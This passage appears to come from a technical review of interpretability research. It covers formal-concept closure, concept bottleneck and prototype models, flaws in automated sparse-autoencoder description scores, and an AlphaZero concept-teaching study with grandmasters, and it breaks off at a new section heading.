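Concept closure, which corresponds to grounding, takes its definition of a concept from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory of tables that record which objects have which properties. The definition starts with a set of objects and a set of sentences, such as "it is black". A concept is a group of these sentences paired with a group of these objects, where the objects are exactly those for which all the sentences are true, and the sentences are exactly those that are true of all the objects. *Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) describes such a pair as a maximal group of objects together with all the attributes they share.

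Suppose that the available words for the four coloured shapes are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". The red square and the red circle form a concept because "red" is the only word true of both, and they are the only pictures it is true of. The blue square and the red circle, the grouping S xor C, do not form a concept because they have no word in common, and an empty list of words fits all four pictures. Ten of the 16 possible sets of pictures belong to concepts.

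Like alignment, closure accepts representation A and rejects B here, but this result depends on the list of sentences. If we add the card player's word for the suit, S xor C becomes a concept. It also becomes one if we add "it is a blue square or a red circle", which any English speaker understands. If we allowed every sentence with "or", all 16 sets would become concepts, so the condition would exclude nothing.

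A translation is sound if the translated word covers the same objects as the original:

```
"black" → black objects
"black" → "noir" → black objects
```

Translating "black" as "un", the French for "one", would be unsound. Closure also detects errors that don't show up in the user's predictions, such as swapping zero and one, which leaves every exclusive-or unchanged. If someone swaps "red" with "blue" and "square" with "circle", the translation is unsound because "red" then covers the blue pictures.

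### The student and the researcher

Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a family of functions that the user can reason with, such as weighted sums. It must be the same function whether we treat it as a probabilistic model directly or first as one of the user's mental models:

```
interpretable model → probabilistic model
interpretable model → mental model → probabilistic model
```

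Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two yes-or-no inputs and answers "yes" with probability

σ(α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β)

where σ turns any score into a probability. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is the exclusive or of the inputs. With α = 4 and β = −2, the score is 2 if exactly one input is 1 and −2 otherwise, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

A student can reason only with scores of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Matching the model when both inputs are 0 requires b = −2, and matching it when only one input is 1 requires both weights to be 4. When both inputs are 1, the student's score is then 6, which gives a probability of 0.998, while the model gives 0.12. A researcher can also use the term a₃·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 0 unless both inputs are 1. Setting a₃ = −8 lowers the score from 6 to −2 and matches the model in every case, so the model is interpretable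 to the researcher but not to the student.

This result follows from what we assumed about the student. A real student could memorise the four answers. The student could also use a weighted sum after learning a word for "exactly one of the two", because if D is the value of that concept, the score is 4D − 2. A new word can substitute for a new kind of reasoning, so it is hard to specify a person's vocabulary and mental models separately.

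### A user with a fixed dictionary

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), which shares six of the paper's seven authors, proposes a different set of conditions. It describes an idealised user with a fixed vocabulary, a rule that gives each word a meaning, and limited time. This user might judge an object to be round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and therefore "small and round" to degree 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A model is interpretable to this user if it applies the words as the user does, its output depends only on the shared concepts, and it combines them in a way the user can follow.

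Here, a user and a model agree about a word such as "size" if any change to an object that raises the user's score for that word also raises the model's. This resembles monotonicity in the work of Marconato and colleagues, except that the model's score cannot fall as the user's rises. Agreement also differs from closure, because a model could rank apples by redness exactly as the user does but apply the word "red" only to the reddest few. Its scores would change in the same direction as the user's, but its word would cover fewer objects.

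The limit on how the model combines concepts also restricts how its output can change when a concept changes. For example, the value of a linear function at any point is the average of its values at equal distances on either side. For c², that average is ((c + δ)² + (c − δ)²)/2 = c² + δ², which is δ² higher than the function's value at c, so a user who can follow only linear functions could not follow it.

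*The Standard Interpretable Model* tests how three models used to label concepts automatically apply the word "red". The test images were copies of one handwritten digit, each redder than the last. For CLIP, the score was each image's similarity to the word "red", while Moondream2 and Qwen2 had to pick the redder of two images. All three orderings differed considerably from the true one, and Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped sides. The researchers then sorted some example images by redness and used Moondream2's internal representation to match each test image to its nearest example. This recovered the order perfectly, though it requires someone who can sort the examples. Moondream2's representation therefore contained the information, but the model didn't use it when answering.

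According to the paper, a model's interpretability is objective once the conditions are fixed, and measuring it requires no user study. This is true of the last two conditions if somebody has already specified what the user can follow. But measuring agreement about words requires comparing the model's scores with the user's, which somebody has to collect.

The paper also concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. The evidence comes from small language models trained on simple stories with 623 concepts. A plain bottleneck model had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, so it predicted text far less well. Adding an unlabelled component closed most of the gap without changing what the concept-based part learned, but switching that component off returned perplexity to roughly the level of the plain bottleneck. The component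 also allows the output to change while every concept stays the same, which violates the paper's own condition on outputs.

### A table from concepts to images

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that lets the user see which objects a concept covers. The model cuts a photograph into parts, such as the hair or the nose. It compares each part with a fixed set of learned prototypes and assigns the part the concepts of the prototype it most resembles. An ordinary predictor then computes the label from the concepts.

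The user can read a table that lists each prototype's picture and concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" means "looks like the first picture or looks like the second". To prevent a prototype from holding information its picture doesn't show, the model converts the picture back into a code and uses only that code. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real training image.

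The model was about as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck model, except on faces. The concept figures give equal weight to cases where a concept is present and cases where it is absent.

| Dataset | Concepts, bottleneck | Concepts, prototypes | Label, bottleneck | Label, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Celebrity faces | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
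| Birds | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

People can also use the table to repair the model. The researchers trained the model on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, so a prototype might show a 1 but be labelled "5". Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary bottleneck model has no such table, so nobody can repair it this way.

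The evidence that people can read the table is weaker. It consists of example rows in which Colamonaco and colleagues say the concepts are clearly recognisable. "Looks like" refers to similarity as the network computes it, which Hoffmann and colleagues showed can differ greatly from the similarity people see. For birds, the model treats the whole photograph as one part, so a row shows an entire bird beside a list of its attributes without indicating which region of the picture shows which attribute. Adding prototypes improves accuracy but gives the user more rows to check.

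### Concept lattices as training signals

Formal concepts are ordered from general to specific in a concept lattice, where more specific concepts have more attributes and cover fewer objects. For example, "animal" and "vertebrate" together cover dogs, cats and tigers, and adding "feline" leaves only cats and tigers. *FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (2024) cites a theorem that every complete lattice is, up to relabelling, the concept lattice of some table. The definition of a concept therefore doesn't determine a particular hierarchy, which depends instead on the objects and attributes someone enters in the table.

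*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) uses a lattice to train an image classifier. The lattice's objects are classes, such as "cat", and its attributes are properties of the whole class. General levels of the lattice supervise early parts of the network, and specific levels supervise later ones. For a photograph of a cat, an early part might have to predict the group "dog, cat or tiger", and later parts narrow this down. To match levels to parts of the network, the method clusters the activations in each part and computes the average number of classes per cluster. It attaches each level to the earliest part where this average is no larger than the average number of classes per concept at that level.

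Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was 91.9%, compared with 88.3% for an ordinary bottleneck model. The clusters also mixed classes less, with an impurity of 0.573 instead of 0.662. Both results concern classes, so they don't show that a person would understand the concepts better.

Vemuri and colleagues also compared the lattice with a hierarchy written by the language model GPT-4. They switched off 1% of the attributes at random, reasoning that a model without concept leakage should lose more accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 91.9% to 60.6% with the lattice, but only from 91.5% to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. On a collection of animal photographs, the lattice model lost just 0.6 percentage points. This test measures how much a model depends on individual concepts rather than leakage. A model that tells cats from dogs entirely by information leaked into "has a tail" would also fail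 if someone switched that concept off.

### Red wings and forked tails

Suppose a dataset contains ten birds with red wings and forked tails, and ten with neither. The name "red wings" covers the first ten birds, and the names that apply to all of those birds are "red wings" and "forked tail". Starting from "forked tail" gives the same birds and names. Under the definition, this is one concept with two names, so translating "red wings" as "forked tail" is sound. If a network responds only to tails, labelling its concept "red wings" would still satisfy closure.

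Adding birds with forked tails and brown wings would make "forked tail" a separate concept, but the concept for "red wings" would still include the name "forked tail". Separating them completely would require a red-winged bird without a forked tail. Words that apply to nothing in the data also merge, so "green" and "triangle" would be the same concept for the four coloured shapes.

The problem is worse when the objects are whole classes, as in the lattices of Vemuri and colleagues, because two attributes merge whenever the same classes have them. The test that Marconato and colleagues propose avoids this problem in principle. Someone who could change the colour of a bird's wings without changing its tail would see that the network doesn't respond. *The Standard Interpretable Model* also defines agreement through such changes. But when nobody can make them, it compares pairs of objects from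 the dataset, and in this dataset every bird with redder wings also has a more forked tail.

Defining "red wings" over all possible birds, including ones that nobody has photographed, would separate the two properties, but nobody could list all those birds or check the translation against them. A more modest remedy is to construct a few test cases. The prototype models allow this, since a user can add a hand-made picture of a red-winged bird with a square tail and see which concepts the network assigns to it. A wrong assignment would expose the confusion, but a correct one would not rule it out for other pictures.

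### Closure by construction?

Barbiero and colleagues say that concept bottleneck models "enforce concept-closure by construction" because they have to use the user's concepts. Work by their own colleagues contradicts this. *The Standard Interpretable Model* finds that bottleneck models only encourage agreement through the training loss, and that no existing method builds it into the architecture. Colamonaco and colleagues, including Barbiero, write that even labelled concepts are not guaranteed to match the intended meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote the first paper, endorses the view that predicting concepts accurately doesn't guarantee an effective bottleneck.

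Measurements of leakage support the same conclusion. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector. Almudévar and colleagues had warned that these richer representations tend to amplify leakage. A third design scored only 0.002, but that was because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

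A leaky concept can satisfy closure, so the conflict is not just a mistaken claim about one kind of model. In the example where all the cats and dogs have tails, the machine's word covers exactly the same animals as the user's, so the translation is sound. The leak is in the values (0.9 for cats and 0.8 for dogs). Closure compares only the sets of objects, so the leak doesn't violate it. We could require the values to record only membership, but then the construction of a bottleneck model with continuous values would not guarantee that it meets the condition.

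The conditions in *The Standard Interpretable Model* do not exclude this case either. The user gives every animal the same score for having a tail, so the model can rank cats above dogs. Its output depends only on its concept value, and a single threshold is easy to follow. The model therefore meets all three conditions even though it explains every cat by its tail. In the experiments on language models, training the predictor on the true concept labels prevented this kind of leakage, but the definition does not require such training.

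### Murphy's objection

Kevin Murphy, who wrote a well-known textbook on probabilistic machine learning, concluded in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. Barbiero and colleagues link this view to the observation that interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of the four conditions in their definition refer explicitly to a user, so the same definition can apply to everyone and still give different results for different people.

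This is a fair answer to the argument that anything relative to a person can't be defined mathematically. "Taller than the user" is relative to a person and still precise. But height is easy to measure, whereas Barbiero and colleagues assume that the user's mental models are given and fix the translation into the user's terms before applying the first condition. Murphy could accept the four diagrams and still object that they don't explain how to find the mental models or the translation, which is the hard part.

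It is also unclear whether these are the right diagrams. Important properties may be missing, and Barbiero and colleagues respond that researchers can add further symmetries. *The Standard Interpretable Model* lists the completeness of its conditions as an open question. In the same year, largely the same group defined agreement about a word in two ways, as covering the same objects and as changing in the same direction. A model that is stricter than its user about what counts as red fails the first test but passes the second.

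## Scoring a concept by how well a description predicts it

A behavioural test counts a concept as understood if someone can predict when it is active. This takes less preparation than checking whether a machine's "red" matches a person's, because for that someone must first record what the person means by the word.

### Finding the odd word out

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Jonathan Chang, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced an early test of this kind for topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Participants saw six words in random order. Five were among the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but common in another. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people would pick "apple". A topic's score is the share of participants who find the intruder, which would average one in six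 if they guessed. Models that were better at predicting unseen documents often did worse on this test, so predictive accuracy was a poor guide to whether people could make sense of the topics.

Participants don't have to name the topic, which makes the test easy to run but limits what it can measure. Someone who thinks the topic is farm animals and someone who thinks it is mammals will both reject "apple". They would disagree about "whale", but unless the test includes a word like that, nobody can tell whose idea matches the topic.

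*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as diagnosing patients. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the number of active concepts, instead of people. It takes the least time and money, but the paper recommends it mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

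### From description to score

Experiments with people are too slow for a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary has tens of thousands of entries. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used language models instead. Their method, which they applied to single neurons, has four steps:

1. Collect passages that activate the neuron, and record its activation on each token.
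2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a language model only the description and some other passages, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the activations on "She ordered coffee and cake" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the prediction is 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97. It would be the same if the prediction for "coffee" were 1 instead of 10, because correlation ignores scale.

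Researchers later applied the same procedure to sparse autoencoders and added simpler tasks. In detection, the scorer (the model that makes the predictions) judges whether a passage contains anything that fits the description. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit. Random guessing is right half the time on both tasks if active and inactive passages count equally.

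A description score does not distinguish the two representations of the four coloured shapes, because both can score perfectly. "Squares" predicts every value of S, and "blue squares and red circles" predicts every value of S xor C. A high score shows that words can convey the pattern, even if nobody had a concept for it before. This is a weaker requirement than the immediate understanding that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted.

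Some recent versions test whether a description predicts how strongly an entry responds. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scorer sorts 50 documents into groups by their predicted activation, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true groups. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the scorer predicts which of two images has the higher activation.

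The score also depends on which inactive passages are used. For an entry that responds only to coffee, the description "drinks" would score well if none of the inactive passages mentioned other drinks, such as tea. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds passages that activate a different entry with a similar direction, but not the entry being described. It also uses two language models that test each other's descriptions. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model uses the description to write new test cases, some that should activate the entry and others that have a related meaning but should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a description that succeeds on 90% of the cases that should activate the entry and 30% of those that should not scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45.

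In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) consider a description weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of activating examples, which is all the original self-explaining network offered. They rate correct predictions on unseen examples as moderate evidence, and tests with difficult inactive examples and counterexamples as stronger evidence.

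### Right answers without the description

A scorer can show that a description is good only if the description is needed to answer correctly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that it often isn't needed. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes autoencoder entries with their descriptions, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Chen examined 500 random entries from the language model GPT-2 small. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token, because the software had centred each passage on its strongest activation. The marks in active passages therefore nearly always included the ninth token, but the marks in inactive passages almost never did.

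A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark was right 97.9% of the time, while the language models given the description were right 83.8% of the time. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in inactive passages were instead in random positions, the rule would score 88.0%, and its advantage would no longer be statistically clear. But another rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 96.9%.

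The original OpenAI data have a different flaw, which is that they list the passages with the strongest activations first. As a result, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five passages had a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, which were based on descriptions.

The language models did not necessarily use these shortcuts. On the few fuzzing items where the ninth-token rule was wrong (16 per scorer), they rarely made the same mistake. Chen also built a test from ordinary text cut at random points, which removes the position cue. On this test, a commercial decision model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between entries. The descriptions clearly contained useful information, but the stored scores alone could not have established this.

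### Partly random autoencoders

A good description also doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the concepts it was supposed to. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial activations with known concepts. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

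When every concept was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. BatchTopK, for example, had an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the concepts. In a more realistic version, where some concepts were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

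The uneven distribution of concepts helps explain how reconstruction could be so much better than recovery. The most common 9% of concepts account for about 59% of all activations, so an autoencoder that learned only these could reconstruct a large part of the data. The artificial concepts were independent of each other, unlike those in real text, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder.

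Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so they compared trained autoencoders with versions that were partly random. If a measure shows that training has found meaningful concepts, the trained versions should do much better. There were three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each entry should be active.
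- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, so chance largely determines which passages activate an entry. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The autoencoders were trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each of 200 random entries, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 of the passages with the strongest activations. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to classify 50 active and 50 inactive passages. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder. For the soft-frozen version, it was 0.87 in the paper's abstract and 0.88 in its main text. Each score comes from a single training run.

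The table shows three other measures for BatchTopK, averaged over three runs. Probing measures how well the best single entry predicts a labelled property, such as a text's language or sentiment. Editing measures whether changing concept values can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
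| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their baselines' performance when they conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. In the abstract, they compare the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each measure, but no single baseline did well on all of them. Across two models and several layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing.

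The soft-frozen baseline is also only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was initially perpendicular to it. More importantly, the baseline's encoder is free to learn, and the description score depends only on when an entry is active. The close result therefore mainly shows that the score is insensitive to the dictionary directions, which determine what an entry contributes to the reconstruction.

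The frozen encoder is a better test of whether random activation patterns can get high scores. It did much worse, but about 30% of its entries still scored above 0.7. A language model's activations already group similar texts together, so the passages furthest along a random direction presumably often share something that a description can capture.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model instead of the autoencoder. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of transformers, the networks behind most current language models, whose parameters had been set at random. They did this for transformers of many sizes. In many settings, the description scores and reconstruction errors were similar to those for trained transformers.

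One likely reason is that text has patterns of its own. A transformer with random weights still starts with the same vector every time it receives the word "coffee", so an autoencoder can learn an entry for that word even though the transformer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract a concept is, since detecting a single word requires much less of a model than detecting a topic.

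A high description score is not evidence that a model uses the pattern described, because even a trained model's activations can contain information that the model never uses. To find out whether an entry matters, researchers have to change its value and observe the output. *From Input to Output* gives each entry a separate score for how well a description predicts these effects.

Even a successful intervention can be misleading about how a model normally produces its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that the model did not use before the edit.

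### Changing one attribute

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for measures that do distinguish trained autoencoders from random ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, they replaced written descriptions with existing human labels, using photographs of birds labelled with attributes and everyday scenes labelled with objects.

The method first looks for the entries that best match each label. F₁ measures the match as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the images with both the label and an active entry, FP those with only an active entry, and FN those with only the label. Suppose 20 birds have striped bellies, and an entry is active for 12 of them and for no other birds. Its F₁ is 24/(24 + 0 + 8) = 0.75. The method then looks for another entry that covers the remaining birds. If one is active for exactly those eight, the pair has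 an F₁ of 1.

Klotz and colleagues' procedure counts a group of entries as active if any of them is active. This handles a concept that the autoencoder has split into separate cases. It wouldn't help with their other example, where striped bellies are represented by one entry for stripes and another for bellies, because the group would also be active for striped wings and plain bellies.

A match can still be a coincidence, as with the red-winged birds that all had forked tails. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and checked the results by hand. These pairs approximate the knobs Marconato and colleagues imagined, which change one concept at a time.

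The second measure, TAPAScore, is the average rise in activity of the entries matched to the new attribute plus the average fall for those matched to the old one. Each group of entries counts as either active or inactive. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" group switches off in 50%, with no changes the other way, the score is 1.1 out of 2. In the everyday scenes, the maximum is 1 because the edit only removes an object.

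TAPAScore was close to 0 for untrained autoencoders and random activations, and the matching score was also clearly lower for them. Three existing measures did not reliably separate them from trained autoencoders, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

The two new measures sometimes disagreed. For TopK autoencoders trained on birds, larger dictionaries generally matched the labels better, but their TAPAScore dropped sharply after an early peak. Across all settings, the two scores were positively correlated on birds. On everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero when several entries could match a label and negative when only one could. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the largest they tested had only 4,096 entries, far fewer than is common for language models.

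The framework is called "human-grounded", although nobody has to predict anything or perform a task. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, it is a functionally grounded measure based on human labels. It can detect only concepts that the annotators labelled, and it is no more reliable than their labels.

### Coffee and coffins

Written descriptions don't have this restriction, but they can be wrong in ways that are hard to anticipate. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined published autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1. One feature in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee as expected, including in German and Japanese. Another, in layer 29, was described as "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin".

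The model's output was consistent with this. Given a sentence about a funeral that broke off after "lowered the", the model normally continued with "coffin". When the researchers strongly suppressed the entry, it used words like "casket" instead. Similarly, an entry described as being about Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals".

The description "references to coffee" could still score well in an ordinary test. Suppose 4% of the passages that activate the entry are about coffins. A test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages would include about two coffin passages. A scorer that follows the description would get those two wrong and could get the rest right, for a score of 98%. Writing test cases from the description might not reveal the mistake either, because someone looking for near misses would probably think of tea before coffins.

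Ronge and colleagues also found entries with similar descriptions that behaved differently. Five entries in layer 18 had descriptions related to coffee, and the researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each description, such as "Urban roast bar" for the entry about cafés. The intended entry had the strongest response to only two of the five lists. The entry for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" didn't respond to "coffee" on its own, but did respond after phrases like "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Another entry, described as being about climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

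The researchers found these examples while exploring, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on these descriptions for safety.

### Where descriptions fail

A low description score could mean that the description is poor or that the entry has no clear pattern to describe. *DECODE*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), presents an interactive tool that helps experts tell these cases apart. It displays descriptions from three language models, each with three automatic scores, alongside passages that activate the entry. Experts then assign each entry to one of five categories:

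- The descriptions fit the entry.
- They miss a pattern in spelling or form, as with "coff".
- They miss a pattern in context, such as a topic or tone.
- The entry is noisy, with no coherent pattern.
- Two entries divide one concept in an arbitrary way.

Three experts each used the tool for about two hours, and a classifier extended their judgements to all 16,384 entries of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9b. The classifier put 45–51% of the entries in the first category and 43–46% in the noisy one. If this is right, better descriptions would fix only a small part of the problem.

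To check these judgements, a language model and one of the paper's authors labelled 233 entries separately from the experts. Measured against these labels, a baseline that used only fixed thresholds on the automatic measures recognised 10% of the noisy entries and labelled 58% of them as well explained. The experts recognised 67–87% of the noisy entries but only 55–75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the baseline. On a measure that weights all five categories equally, the individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, the baseline scored 0.36, and the three experts combined scored 0.62.

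This comparison has weaknesses. The baseline accepted an average description score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a stricter threshold might have done better. The author also read the language model's reasons before deciding the final labels, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge are not independent ground truth.

The experts also found a kind of failure that scoring entries one at a time cannot detect. One entry responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", and another responded only to "state". Each description was accurate on its own, and one of the experts noticed the arbitrary gap only by comparing the two entries.

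None of the automatic scores measures whether a particular person understands a description. A language model may make good predictions from a description full of medical terms that a patient would not understand. Descriptions can also influence the people checking them. One of the three experts read a summary of the descriptions before the passages, and later had to reverse three judgements. The other two formed their own idea first and did not have this problem.

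### Comparing methods with an imperfect score

Description scores can still help compare methods despite these faults. If researchers test two autoencoders with the same passages and the same scorer, a flaw that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. Heap and colleagues still call the common measures "useful but insufficient proxies", and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders. The score did separate Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained autoencoder from the one with a frozen encoder.

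Chen provides some evidence that a flawed test can still largely preserve rankings. Jev's scores for 49 entries were generally higher on the stored passages than on ordinary text, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. A test planned in advance did not show that the position cue had changed the order. These findings cover only one scorer and the ranking of entries, not of autoencoders. Chen also cites a study by van der Ben and colleagues in which the choice of texts and examples affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did, so comparing scores from papers with different procedures is risky.

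Even within one study, designs with nearly equal description scores can differ greatly in other ways. Jin and colleagues compared four designs that had almost the same description score, but some had far more absorption than others.

Comparing each score with a suitable baseline would make it more informative. Klotz and colleagues subtract the matching score of an untrained autoencoder, because a larger dictionary has more chances to match a label by accident. Korznikov and colleagues suggest testing new designs against partly random versions of the same designs. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can achieve on the same passages without using the description.

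## Teaching people concepts they do not yet have

A description of a machine's concept helps only readers who already understand the words in it. Marconato and colleagues treat a person's vocabulary H as fixed, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set a similar limit when they asked for an immediate interpretation. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and her co-authors have in effect proposed dropping the requirement that interpretation be immediate. If a machine has a useful concept that people lack, people could learn it, as they learn the technical terms of a new subject.

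### Finding concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

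They represented a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. For a given position, the search produces the continuation that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a worse one. The method looks for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

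v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Adding worse continuations that branch off at later moves narrows the set of possible directions. (As printed, v = 0 satisfies every inequality, so the computation presumably requires some minimum difference.) Many directions may still fit, and the method then selects one that involves few neurons. This is an inductive bias, which every method without labels needs.

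Many of the resulting concepts are familiar or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. Its top move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

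As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved less on the concept's positions, as expected, but also improved less on random positions. The students trained on the concept's examples therefore seem to have learned some general chess skill as well.

To test novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on games between grandmasters, and derived a set of basic directions from each. A concept passed if, for every number of directions, AlphaZero's directions could reconstruct its vector v more accurately than the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 1.7% of the original candidates. However, the test compares how AlphaZero's network represents the games, not what the players know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely have a chance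 to play could pass as new.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Schut and colleagues expected players at the limit of human knowledge to have the best chance of learning something just beyond it. Each player worked on three or four concepts, different from those of the other players, in three phases:

1. Solve four puzzles for each concept.
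2. Study the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. Solve four new puzzles for each concept.

A solution was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying | Change in percentage points |
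|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published change for the fourth player is 6 points, apparently because the calculation used 16 puzzles in both phases.)

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be significant, though the evidence is much weaker than the published error suggests. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The scores also came from only four people, one of whom accounts for five of the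 11 additional correct answers.

The lack of a human control group is a bigger problem. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions, as some of the student networks did, or took the second test without studying. The players may simply have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves and are harder to influence in this way. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The results make it plausible that experts can learn something from concepts extracted without labels, but can't show how large the effect is, which concepts people can learn, or whether weaker players would benefit.

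### The case for new words

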